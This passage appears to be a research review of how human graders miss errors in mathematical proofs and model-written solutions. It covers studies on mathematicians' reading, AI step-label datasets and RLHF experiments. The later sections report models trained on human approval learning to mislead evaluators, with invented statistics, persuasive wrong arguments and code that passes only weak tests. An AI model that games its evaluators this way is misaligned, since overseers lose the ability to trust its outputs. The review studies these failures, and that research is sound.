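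An expert who marks such a step as correct may have overlooked the gap, or may have seen it and filled it in. In Inglis and Alcock's study, 5 of 12 mathematicians and 4 of 18 undergraduates accepted this argument. The difference is too small to show that experts are more lenient about gaps, but expertise did not help here the way it did with circularity.

### How mathematicians check a line

Weber's recordings resemble step grading more than the verdicts on whole proofs do, because they show what the mathematicians did with each line. Besides the four student arguments, the mathematicians judged up to four harder ones in number theory, which Weber presented as submissions to a mathematics journal. They read 225 assertions that they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide about 6. In the other 77 cases, they were unsure at first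 and then found a reason to accept the line.

Few of those reasons were proofs. In 48 cases the mathematicians reasoned from the properties of the numbers involved, but only 15 of these came close to a full proof. In 19 cases they relied on examples. Sometimes an example gave them good reason to accept the claim by showing why it had to be true in general. In six cases they just looked for a counterexample and found none, and in two they accepted a general claim after checking a single instance. One mathematician accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, after trying only a = 2.

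That claim happens to be true, but the argument about primes shows how the same habit could fail. Its author tries to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4 by first supposing that there are only finitely many. Their product plus 4 also leaves remainder 1, and none of those primes divides it. The author then claims that every number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1, which produces a contradiction.

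This lemma is false, and 9 is a counterexample. If the list consisted of 5 and 13, the new number would be 5 × 13 + 4 = 69, which leaves remainder 1, but its prime factors, 3 and 23, both leave remainder 3. The lemma holds for 5, 13, 17, 25 and 29, so a reader who tried only one or two of these numbers would find nothing wrong.

All 20 mathematicians in the two studies rejected the argument, so none of them accepted a few convenient examples as enough. Eight of the 18 undergraduates accepted the argument. The theorem is true and the rest of the reasoning is sound, so a reader can catch the error at only one line.

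### Do mathematicians read for structure first?

Weber concluded that seven of his eight mathematicians worked in two phases. They first identified the method of proof, mainly by checking what the author had assumed, and then examined the individual lines. When one of them reached n = 3m in the circular argument, he said the author was assuming the conclusion and immediately rejected the argument. Several described the first phase as an overview. One said he read through a proof to get "the flow of it" and then went back for the details.

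Weber and Mejía-Ramos later named the two ways of reading "zooming out" and "zooming in". Zooming out means treating a proof as a few large moves and asking whether they fit together, while zooming in means checking how each line follows from the ones before it. They suggested that mathematicians sometimes validate a proof by zooming out, without working through every inference.

Inglis and Alcock used their eye-tracking data to test whether mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. If they do, their eyes should reach the last line early. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their total reading time, and the undergraduates two-thirds of the way through. The figures were almost the same for the valid proof about multiples of 3, where skimming the two cases first might have helped.

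The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants, so they counted how often each reader of the argument about primes went from a line back to the previous one and then returned. On average, the mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that did not, while the students did it 5.0 more times. The students also spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with the mathematicians' 45%. Most of the logic is in the words between the formulas, so this fits the earlier finding that students notice faults in notation and overlook faults in structure. However, eye movements don't show why people look where they do, and the students may have spent longer on formulas partly because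 they found them harder to read.

Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected in 2013 that averages can hide skimming by some readers on some proofs. They looked at individual readings and argued that half of the mathematicians had finished a first pass through one of the proofs within 30% of their reading time. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that a single early glance at the last line may mean nothing. One mathematician glanced there after 0.6% of the reading time, then read the proof roughly in order and did not return to the last line until 51% had passed. After examining all the eye movements for that proof, they concluded that no one had completed a first pass in much less than 30% of the time, which is slow for skimming.

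Inglis and Alcock had suggested three explanations for why mathematicians report skimming when their eye movements show no sign of it. The first was that Weber's participants were describing how they read to understand a proof, not how they check one. But Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between the two kinds of reading. The second was that the proofs were too short to need an overview. But Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked experts' eyes as they read whole research papers and again found no evidence of skimming. The remaining explanation is that mathematicians are wrong about how they read. One participant in the 2012 study said that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not match that description.

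The evidence against skimming is strong, but it is compatible with some of what Weber observed. A reader can often identify the method of proof from its opening lines. One of Weber's mathematicians read "Suppose to the contrary that n is not a multiple of 3" and immediately recognised a proof by contradiction. Another saw that the argument full of errors began with odd n² and looked down the page to check that the even case was there. Neither had to skim the whole argument. Mathematicians may well pay attention to structure from the start while reading the lines more or less in order.

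Readers would miss different errors depending on which of the two ways they read. Someone who judged only the overall plan could overlook an arithmetic slip, a false lemma or an unsupported step. The argument about primes has a reasonable plan, and the mathematicians could reject it only because they examined the line with the lemma.

Someone who checked only whether each line follows from the previous ones could overlook a missing case or a proof of the wrong statement. Selden and Selden quote a textbook exercise that claims that if m² is odd, then m is odd. The proof assumes that m is odd, sets m = 2k + 1, and correctly derives that m² is odd. Each of these steps follows, but together they prove the converse. The proof then ends by restating the claim, so a careful grader could object to the last line. Without that line, no step would be wrong, and the grader would have to compare the proof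 with the theorem to find the fault, as with a missing case.

### Authors and standards

Who wrote a proof may also affect how hard a reader looks for errors. Six of the eight mathematicians told Weber they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four said they would be quicker to assume a puzzling step was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to find a justification if the proof was a colleague's. One admitted this might be unfair, but said he would never finish grading if he gave every student the same benefit of the doubt.

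These are statements about what the mathematicians would do, and what they said about skimming did not match their behaviour. Inglis and Alcock cite another case in which mathematicians described their own behaviour inaccurately, a 2009 study by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos on how authority affects the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments. Still, if Weber's participants do have the habit they described, it would raise the miss rate for trusted authors and the false-alarm rate for distrusted ones.

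Some apparent misses are disagreements about what a proof must contain. Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians split evenly over an argument that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm. The usual formula for integrating a power of x fails for 1/x because it would require dividing by zero. The author avoids this by taking a limit as the power approaches −1, and uses "properties of e" to do so. One mathematician objected that the author had not defined e or the logarithm, and that textbooks usually define the logarithm as this integral. She expected the argument to work, but couldn't tell what the author was allowed to assume. Another thought it was probably valid but relied on many hidden assumptions.

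A larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), also found substantial disagreement among 109 research mathematicians who judged one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most still considered the proof valid. An answer key that called the proof invalid would count everyone who had accepted it as having missed an error, whether or not the objection changed their mind.

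## Step labels on mathematical solutions, 2021 to 2025

AI developers needed labels for thousands of solutions, whereas mathematics educators had given their readers a handful of arguments with flaws the educators already knew. The graders' own labels were usually the only record of which steps were wrong, so errors that graders missed generally went unnoticed. Most projects reported how often graders agreed or how many errors they found, not how many they missed. Many of the math problems came from two sets published in 2021, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (problems from high-school competitions).

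### Labels and hidden checks in PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the OpenAI project that produced PRM800K. Labellers rated each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and free of computations that are hard to verify. A positive step also had to move the solution forward. Every other step was negative. A negative label therefore doesn't always mean an error, because a labeller who followed the instructions would also reject a true line that made no sense in context.

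The label also omits the type of error. One problem in PRM800K asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20 factorial. The third step of one solution writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The labeller rated the first two steps, which only announce a plan, as neutral, rated the third as negative and stopped. The record contains only the ratings and doesn't identify the error as an arithmetic slip, so a researcher counting such slips in PRM800K would have to reread the solutions.

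OpenAI collected data that could yield a miss rate. Before the main phase, every labeller answered 30 screening questions for which the researchers had already decided which steps a person could reasonably mark as incorrect. The researchers admitted only labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If they counted agreement by question, a labeller could disagree on seven of the 30 and still pass, and someone whose long-run agreement was 65% would pass about one time in eight.

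The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more such problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling. They removed labellers whose work declined too much and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. Lightman and colleagues do not report how accurate the labellers were or which mistakes were common. The 75% agreement was an entry requirement, and a labeller with less than full agreement might have missed errors, flagged correct steps, or both.

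### Solutions chosen to be convincing

Lightman and colleagues also selected the solutions that labellers saw. In a small first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several possible next steps at each point. In the main phase, the researchers generated whole solutions and kept mostly "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which reached a wrong final answer but got high scores from their best process reward model. The model had misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labels on them were more useful for training than labels on obvious errors. The researchers retrained the model on the new labels between rounds. In the main phase, 13% of the solutions ended in a correct answer, compared with 85% in the first phase.

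In a simulation that used a large model in place of human labellers, similarly favouring convincing solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. The simulation could not show how this choice affected which errors people missed. Convincing solutions probably contain subtler errors than ordinary ones, so a miss rate measured on them would overestimate the rate for ordinary solutions.

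The choice may also have preserved the labellers' blind spots. If labellers regularly accept a certain kind of invalid inference, a model trained on their labels will learn to score it highly. The next round will then contain more of these inferences for the same labellers to accept.

Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so they could tell that most solutions had gone wrong somewhere. This probably made them more willing to flag steps. A labeller who had overlooked the first error also had a reason to keep looking, and might then flag a later step that only inherited the mistake, leaving the original error labelled as correct.

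### When a wrong answer exposes a miss

A solution with a wrong final answer must contain a mistake, so a grader who accepts all of its steps has missed at least one. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of misses, even when researchers have planted no errors.

Tyen and colleagues published grader agreement figures for BIG-Bench Mistake, their set of model-written solutions to simple reasoning tasks. At least three people graded each solution, and they used the majority label. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects, 0.996 for logical deduction, 0.984 for multistep arithmetic and 0.979 for sorting words. For a fifth task, matching brackets, a program produced most of the labels.

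In multistep arithmetic, 255 of the 300 solutions had wrong final answers, but the graders marked a mistake in only 238. At least 17 solutions with wrong answers, or nearly 7%, therefore had no marked mistake. Some of these may not be real misses, because the researchers required an exact text match and would have counted a correct answer in an unusual format as wrong. In the remaining cases, most of the graders overlooked an error, although they agreed almost perfectly on this task.

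The same check finds no misses in the other three tasks, where graders marked mistakes in more solutions than had wrong answers. In one word-sorting solution, the fourth step leaves "hypochlorite" out of the ordering, although the final answer puts it back in the right place. The graders caught this omission, which was fairly easy because they could compare the step with the list of words in the question. Graders can't check a proof for missing premises this way, because it doesn't come with a list of the premises it needs.

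### Why agreement is not detection

Suppose three people grade a step that contains an error, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, the majority accepts the wrong step about 22% of the time, and all three give the same verdict only 37% of the time. If all three instead always miss the same 30% of errors, they agree on every step, but their labels are worse than in the first case because the majority accepts 30% of the wrong steps.

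Extra graders therefore help more with lapses of attention than with errors that most people find convincing. Psychologists and mathematics educators have found many of these convincing errors, such as invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions.

Graders can also disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who first had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. If the three did not agree on the first wrong step, or that there was none, the researchers added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. The table shows how often the first three were unanimous.

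| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad level) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These percentages cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. They discarded about 30% of the original solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed. The first three experts were unanimous on slightly less than half of all the original solutions, including the discarded ones.

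Experts clearly found the harder problems more difficult to grade. Some told the researchers that they hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. In the table, two experts who reject the same solution but name different steps count as disagreeing, so the figures don't show that experts missed half of the errors in Omni-MATH. Experts who find no error have only one answer to give, so agreement would be lower on flawed solutions even if every expert noticed that something was wrong.

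In under 1% of cases, the experts agreed that every step was correct even though the final answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues also discarded these solutions, most of which were for olympiad-level problems. This figure is a minimum for missed errors, and probably a low one, because the experts could see the correct answer. When a flawed solution reached the correct answer, there was no wrong answer to reveal an error that all three experts had missed.

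For *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) recruited teachers to mark the first error in incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. A second teacher labelled a tenth of the sample, and Cohen's kappa was 0.75. These teachers may also have been helped by reference solutions, which make errors easier to locate but may lead two teachers to the same line for the same wrong reason, for example because that line looks different from the reference.

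Some projects use agreement to select their graders. *MathDebugger* (2025) employed 30 graduate students and ten reviewers, and excluded the labels of anyone whose accuracy, measured against a consensus reached after review, fell below 90%. This removes careless graders, but it could also remove someone who correctly objects to steps that everyone else accepts. Two reviewers checked each label independently, which reduces this risk if at least one of them sees the error.

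### Counting the errors that graders found

Counting errors by type comes closer to showing which errors people miss, but the counts depend on both how often the model makes each error and how often graders catch it. For *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) had five experts read model-written reasoning on five sets of problems, including GSM8K. The researchers had first tried anonymous online workers but struggled to get accurate labels, even at average rates above $30 an hour. The experts answered yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether it contained an error in an equation or contradicted an earlier step, and took about two and a half minutes per solution.

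The experts found a missing step in 81 of the 200 GSM8K solutions and an arithmetic error in only seven. They also found 58 solutions with general-knowledge errors, 57 with faulty logic or contradictions, and 56 that misstated something in the problem. A solution could have more than one type of error. Across all five sets, 396 of 965 solutions had a missing step and ten had an arithmetic error.

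The experts may have found fewer slips than missing steps because the model made few slips, so the counts don't show that slips are harder to see. For slips to be as common as the missing steps the experts found, the experts would have had to overlook more than 90% of the GSM8K solutions with slips. The counts are therefore fairly good evidence of what the models got wrong, but they can't show whether the experts missed 5% of the slips or 50%.

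ROSCOE also defines "missing step" narrowly, as the absence of something the solution needs to reach the correct answer. Such an omission usually leads to a wrong answer, which gives a grader who knows or works out the correct one a reason to look for the gap. The mathematicians who disagreed over the argument about multiples of 3 had no such warning, because its conclusion was true.

### People scored by planted error

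Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built PRMBench by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a specified type of error. The benchmark has 6,216 items and about 83,000 step labels. It is mainly meant to test process reward models, but three volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent also graded 450 items, 50 of each type.

Eight of the nine types contain planted errors:

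- A **redundant step** can be deleted without affecting the solution.
- **Circular logic** means that the reasoning returns to an earlier step before continuing.
- A **factual falsehood** contradicts an established fact.
- A **contradiction** conflicts with another step in the solution.
- A **wrong-domain rule** is valid elsewhere but not in the problem at hand.
- An **overconfident falsehood** is false and stated with unwarranted certainty.
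- A **missing prerequisite** leaves out a necessary premise or condition.
- A **deceptive alteration** changes a correct statement slightly, so that it still looks right.

The ninth type consists of correct alternative solutions, which test whether graders wrongly reject an unfamiliar method.

PRMBench combines misses and false alarms in a single score, the mean of two F1 scores. The F1 score for wrong steps is

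2 × (wrong steps flagged) ÷ (all steps flagged + all wrong steps).

The F1 score for wrong steps is high only if the grader flags most of the wrong steps and few correct ones. The F1 score for correct steps is calculated the same way, using accepted steps instead of flagged ones.

The imaginary grader described earlier flags 115 of 1,000 steps, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Its F1 score for wrong steps is 140 ÷ 215, or 65.1%. It accepts the other 885 steps, including 855 of the 900 correct ones, so its F1 score for correct steps is 1,710 ÷ 1,785, or 95.8%. The mean of the two scores is 80.5%. The grader missed 30% of the errors, though readers may take a score of about 80% to mean that it missed a fifth.

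Other graders could get almost the same score on the same 1,000 steps.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 on wrong steps | F1 on correct steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 66.4 | 94.7 | 80.6 |
| 30% | 5% | 65.1 | 95.8 | 80.5 |
| 45% | 2% | 63.6 | 96.6 | 80.1 |

Calculating a miss rate from the score therefore also requires the false-alarm rate. Song and colleagues publish both rates for the models they tested, but only the combined score for people.

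People scored 83.8 overall. The next table lists their scores by type, from lowest to highest. The second column gives the average share of steps that were wrong across PRMBench. The last column gives the imaginary grader's score for that share of wrong steps, if its miss rate stayed at 30% and its false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Type of item | Wrong steps | People's score | Imaginary grader's score |
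|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 13% | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| Wrong-domain rule | 14% | 81.3 | 82.2 |
| Missing prerequisite | 20% | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| Circular logic | 27% | 81.7 | 84.2 |
| Deceptive alteration | 17% | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| Factual falsehood | 20% | 84.8 | 83.8 |
| Contradiction | 11% | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| Overconfident falsehood | 12% | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| Correct alternative solution | 0% | 96.2 | 97.4 |

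The imaginary grader's skill is constant, but its score varies by three points across the types of planted error. Its score is higher on items with circular logic because wrong steps are most common there. Compared with the imaginary grader, people did worst on circular logic and missing prerequisites, and best on contradictions and overconfident falsehoods.

The score of 96.2 for the correct alternative solutions is much higher than the others because these solutions contain no wrong steps to miss, so only false alarms could lower it. The volunteer who graded them flagged about 7% of the steps if 96.2 is the F1 score for correct steps, or about 4% if it is the share of steps accepted.

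### Does the ranking hold up?

Each volunteer graded three of the nine types, so no volunteer's scores can be compared across all nine. If one person graded the contradictions and both kinds of falsehood, which had the three highest scores for planted errors, those scores could reflect that person's care rather than the type of error.

The volunteers may also have differed in how readily they flagged steps. A volunteer who missed 32% of the circular steps and flagged 7% of the correct ones would score about 82 on those items. One who missed 31% of the overconfident falsehoods and flagged only 2% of the correct steps would score about 86. These are close to the reported scores, so people may have missed the two kinds of error equally often.

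GPT-4o's results show that this can happen in practice. Song and colleagues gave it a score of 66.8 overall and 62.4 on circular logic, but it missed a smaller share of circular steps (34%) than of wrong steps overall (42%). Its score on circular logic was lower because it flagged 35% of the correct steps in those items, about twice its overall rate of 17%.

The samples are also small. Fifty items with overconfident falsehoods contain about 85 wrong steps. Even if each step were an independent test, a 30% miss rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Wrong steps in the same solution usually come from the same planted error, so the true margin is larger. The five lowest scores are within two points of each other, so their order means little.

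The labels for the planted errors are not always right either. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged just over 92% of them to be plausible solutions with an error of the stated type. In one example from Song and colleagues, the solution needs the product of two sines but uses a formula for their sum. The answer key marks steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but step 9 is a true identity, steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly, and step 14 is a true remark that the detour doesn't help to find the product. A grader who checked whether each line was true would accept these four steps and be scored as missing four errors.

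Redundant steps are not mistakes, so a step grader with ordinary instructions would be right to accept them. In PRMBench, circular logic is a kind of redundancy in which the solution goes from A to C, returns to A, and then reaches B. A grader can notice this by seeing a line twice, but a circular proof, which assumes its own conclusion, may never repeat a line. The score of 81.7 is therefore weak evidence about performance on circular arguments.

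A missing prerequisite is closer to what a mathematician would call an omission, and a wrong-domain rule is often a false intermediate lemma. The low scores for these types fit the idea that people struggle when they have to supply a condition or test a general rule, whereas finding a contradiction only requires comparing two lines on the page.

The models' results give this idea some support, because each model graded every type of error. The four commercial models averaged 61.6 on missing prerequisites and 62.0 on circular logic, their two lowest scores. They scored higher on contradictions (68.6) and factual falsehoods (72.4). Unlike the volunteers, they also did well on wrong-domain rules, averaging 70.4. However, one of the four was GPT-4o, which had written the errors, and the errors that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people.

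### Slips and sign errors remain mixed together

PRMBench has no separate error type for arithmetic slips or sign errors. GPT-4o could have inserted either one as a factual falsehood, a contradiction or a deceptive alteration, so none of the scores measures them alone.

In other projects, the instructions leave some of these errors unrecorded. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), graders looked for flawed reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. They put arithmetic and algebraic mistakes in a single category and could disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. A grader could therefore accept a solution that dropped a minus sign in one line and another in the next, if the two errors cancelled out. *ErrorRadar* (2024) had education experts find and categorise the wrong step in students' work, but only when the student's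 answer was wrong. Its labels cannot show how often the experts would have noticed the same error behind a correct answer.

Sorting the errors by type afterwards would be hard because one error can fit more than one type. In one ProcessBench solution, the goal is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and arrives at 28°. The right-hand side needs a minus sign, and the correct answer is 152°. The experts marked the line with the identity. The mistake could count as a sign error because a minus is missing, or as a false intermediate lemma because the solution relies on an untrue general rule. A grader looking for sign errors might compare the signs in the identity, while one looking for false lemmas might try it on an angle such as 0°, where it would make 1 equal to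 −1.

Golovneva and colleagues came close to the experiment that could separate these types. Besides collecting the experts' labels, they planted errors in correct solutions using simple rules. These included deleting a step and, in mathematical solutions, replacing a number, which produces something like an arithmetic slip, or replacing an operation, which can turn a plus into a minus. They knew what they had changed in every solution and had unaltered solutions to measure false alarms, but they tested automatic scoring methods, not people. Without a reference solution for comparison, these methods could not reliably detect deleted steps, while at least one of them detected each of the other kinds of planted error.

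## Solutions trained to win approval, 2022 to 2024

By 2022, AI developers were training language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people overlook an error, the reward model learns to score outputs containing it highly, and training pushes the first model to produce more of them.

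Psychologists and educators had mostly studied which types of error people overlook. But a model trained to win approval can change the text around an error in ways that may make the error easier to miss, for example by sounding more certain or by avoiding the small mistakes that readers look for first. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers measured how such changes affect the people who check the text, and whether criticism written by another model helps them. Most of these people judged whole answers, often summaries or computer programs, so the results apply only indirectly to step graders.

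### Confident wording and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of model outputs by adding a hidden instruction to the input. They instructed the models to respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way, to respond authoritatively and persuasively, or to use simple or complex language. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions.

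Crowdworkers, who could not see the instructions, marked whether each of 1,500 outputs contained errors of several kinds. The researchers told them to consult Wikipedia or Google for factual errors. Since the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how many outputs each group marked as having a factual error, excluding refusals.

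| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious outputs, where the researchers found the fewest. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they must have missed at least 43% of the faulty cautious outputs and 91% of the faulty authoritative ones.

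Those minimums are rough. If the 300 checked outputs were spread evenly over the five versions, the researchers' rates for cautious and authoritative text come from only about 6 and 14 faulty outputs. The researchers also expected a particular effect. The crowdworkers' rates come from about five times as many outputs and are more reliable.

Hosking and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for each tone, so we can't tell from their figures whether confident text made people less able to find errors or less willing to report them. Willingness probably played a part, because people reported more errors in cautious text even though it had fewer. Crowdworkers' general impressions also affected their verdicts. They marked an output as factually wrong more often when it had been written for a different request, although being irrelevant doesn't make it factually wrong.

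Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. Neither tone nor complexity significantly changed their reports of contradictions, but these were rare in all versions, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

People also rated assertive outputs higher in overall quality (correlation 0.68), so training on such ratings might make models more assertive. At the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. Other researchers also examined tone in a 2025 experiment, but measuring how RLHF affects miss rates required comparing the same model before and after training.

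### The same model before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made that comparison on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging and never saw the same question twice.

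The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was based on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was a general one based on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the official set. This imitated their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

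Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved more of them. The miss rates below cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Wen and colleagues call these misses false positives.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
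| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The table suggests that evaluators accepted more wrong programs than before but rejected about as many correct ones. If the higher miss rate came only from greater leniency, they would also have rejected fewer correct programs. This rough check assumes that training left the share of correct programs unchanged, in which case approval could rise only if evaluators accepted more wrong programs or rejected fewer correct ones. Approval rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so nearly all of the change must have come from accepting more wrong programs.

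By the same calculation, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about eight points with the general reward model, and rejection of correct answers fell by about one. With the task-specific reward model, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about eleven points and rejection of correct answers by about five. Leniency therefore can't explain most of the increase in accepted wrong answers; the trained model's outputs were harder to judge.

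### Which flaws evaluators accepted

The evaluators' written explanations give some idea of why. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators found the later evidence more convincing. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the model also sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, it argued more consistently and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

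In programming, wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed an evaluator's first test, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. One such program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

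Training thus seems to have removed errors that were easy to find, such as contradictions. Many of the remaining errors resemble ones that people struggle to spot in mathematics. Invented evidence is like a false intermediate lemma, because the argument is coherent if the reader believes it. A program that fails only on unusual inputs has something like a case error, which the evaluator can find only by thinking of the missing case. Wen and colleagues did not count the flaws by type, so we can't tell from their examples how much each type contributed to the higher miss rate.

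### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these experiments and found that it had cut most of each reading passage during training. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. Training therefore had little chance of making the answers more accurate, but could still make the arguments more persuasive. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

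They then trained a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the general reward model the full passages. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward model or with human evaluators.

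A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They note that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The critics nevertheless wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect on evaluators.

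The critique doesn't change the finding that evaluators in the reading experiment missed more errors when the arguments were more persuasive, however the model came to write them. It does make it much less certain that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments, because a model that can raise its score by being right is less likely to learn to mislead. The programming result is stronger evidence that training against a weak check makes errors harder to catch.

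### Correct answers that people cannot follow

Rewarding only correct answers can instead make solutions hard to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it whenever its final answer was right. It became more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

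Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions from this model and others. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. As the model's training progressed, the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

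This doesn't mean the miss rate doubled. Each contractor saw roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so the overall error rate is about the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A contractor confused by a rambling solution might reject it even if it is correct. The researchers also classed solutions by their final answers but asked contractors to judge the reasoning, so a contractor who rejected a solution because of a real mistake in the middle would be counted as wrong if the final answer was right.

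Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a model to write solutions that were easier to check. They trained a much smaller model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the small one rated as likely to be correct. They also had the large model produce wrong solutions meant to pass as correct, and added these to the small model's training data so that it would catch more of them in the next round.

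Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as ones written before this training, although the model now solved more problems. The model's accuracy rose about half as much as it did when the model was trained only for correct answers. The researchers call the difference a legibility tax and suggest it might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for readers.

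Early deliberately misleading solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single local flaw in otherwise sound text. People's accuracy in judging these solutions fell from round to round, but this result comes from a pilot study with only ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected their accuracy, and the researchers describe the data as potentially flawed.

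### Time limits and skill

Evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and only 45 seconds to check a long solution. They may have relied on tone and layout because they couldn't check more carefully. The misses might therefore reflect the time limit, or the evaluators' lack of skill, more than the style of the text.

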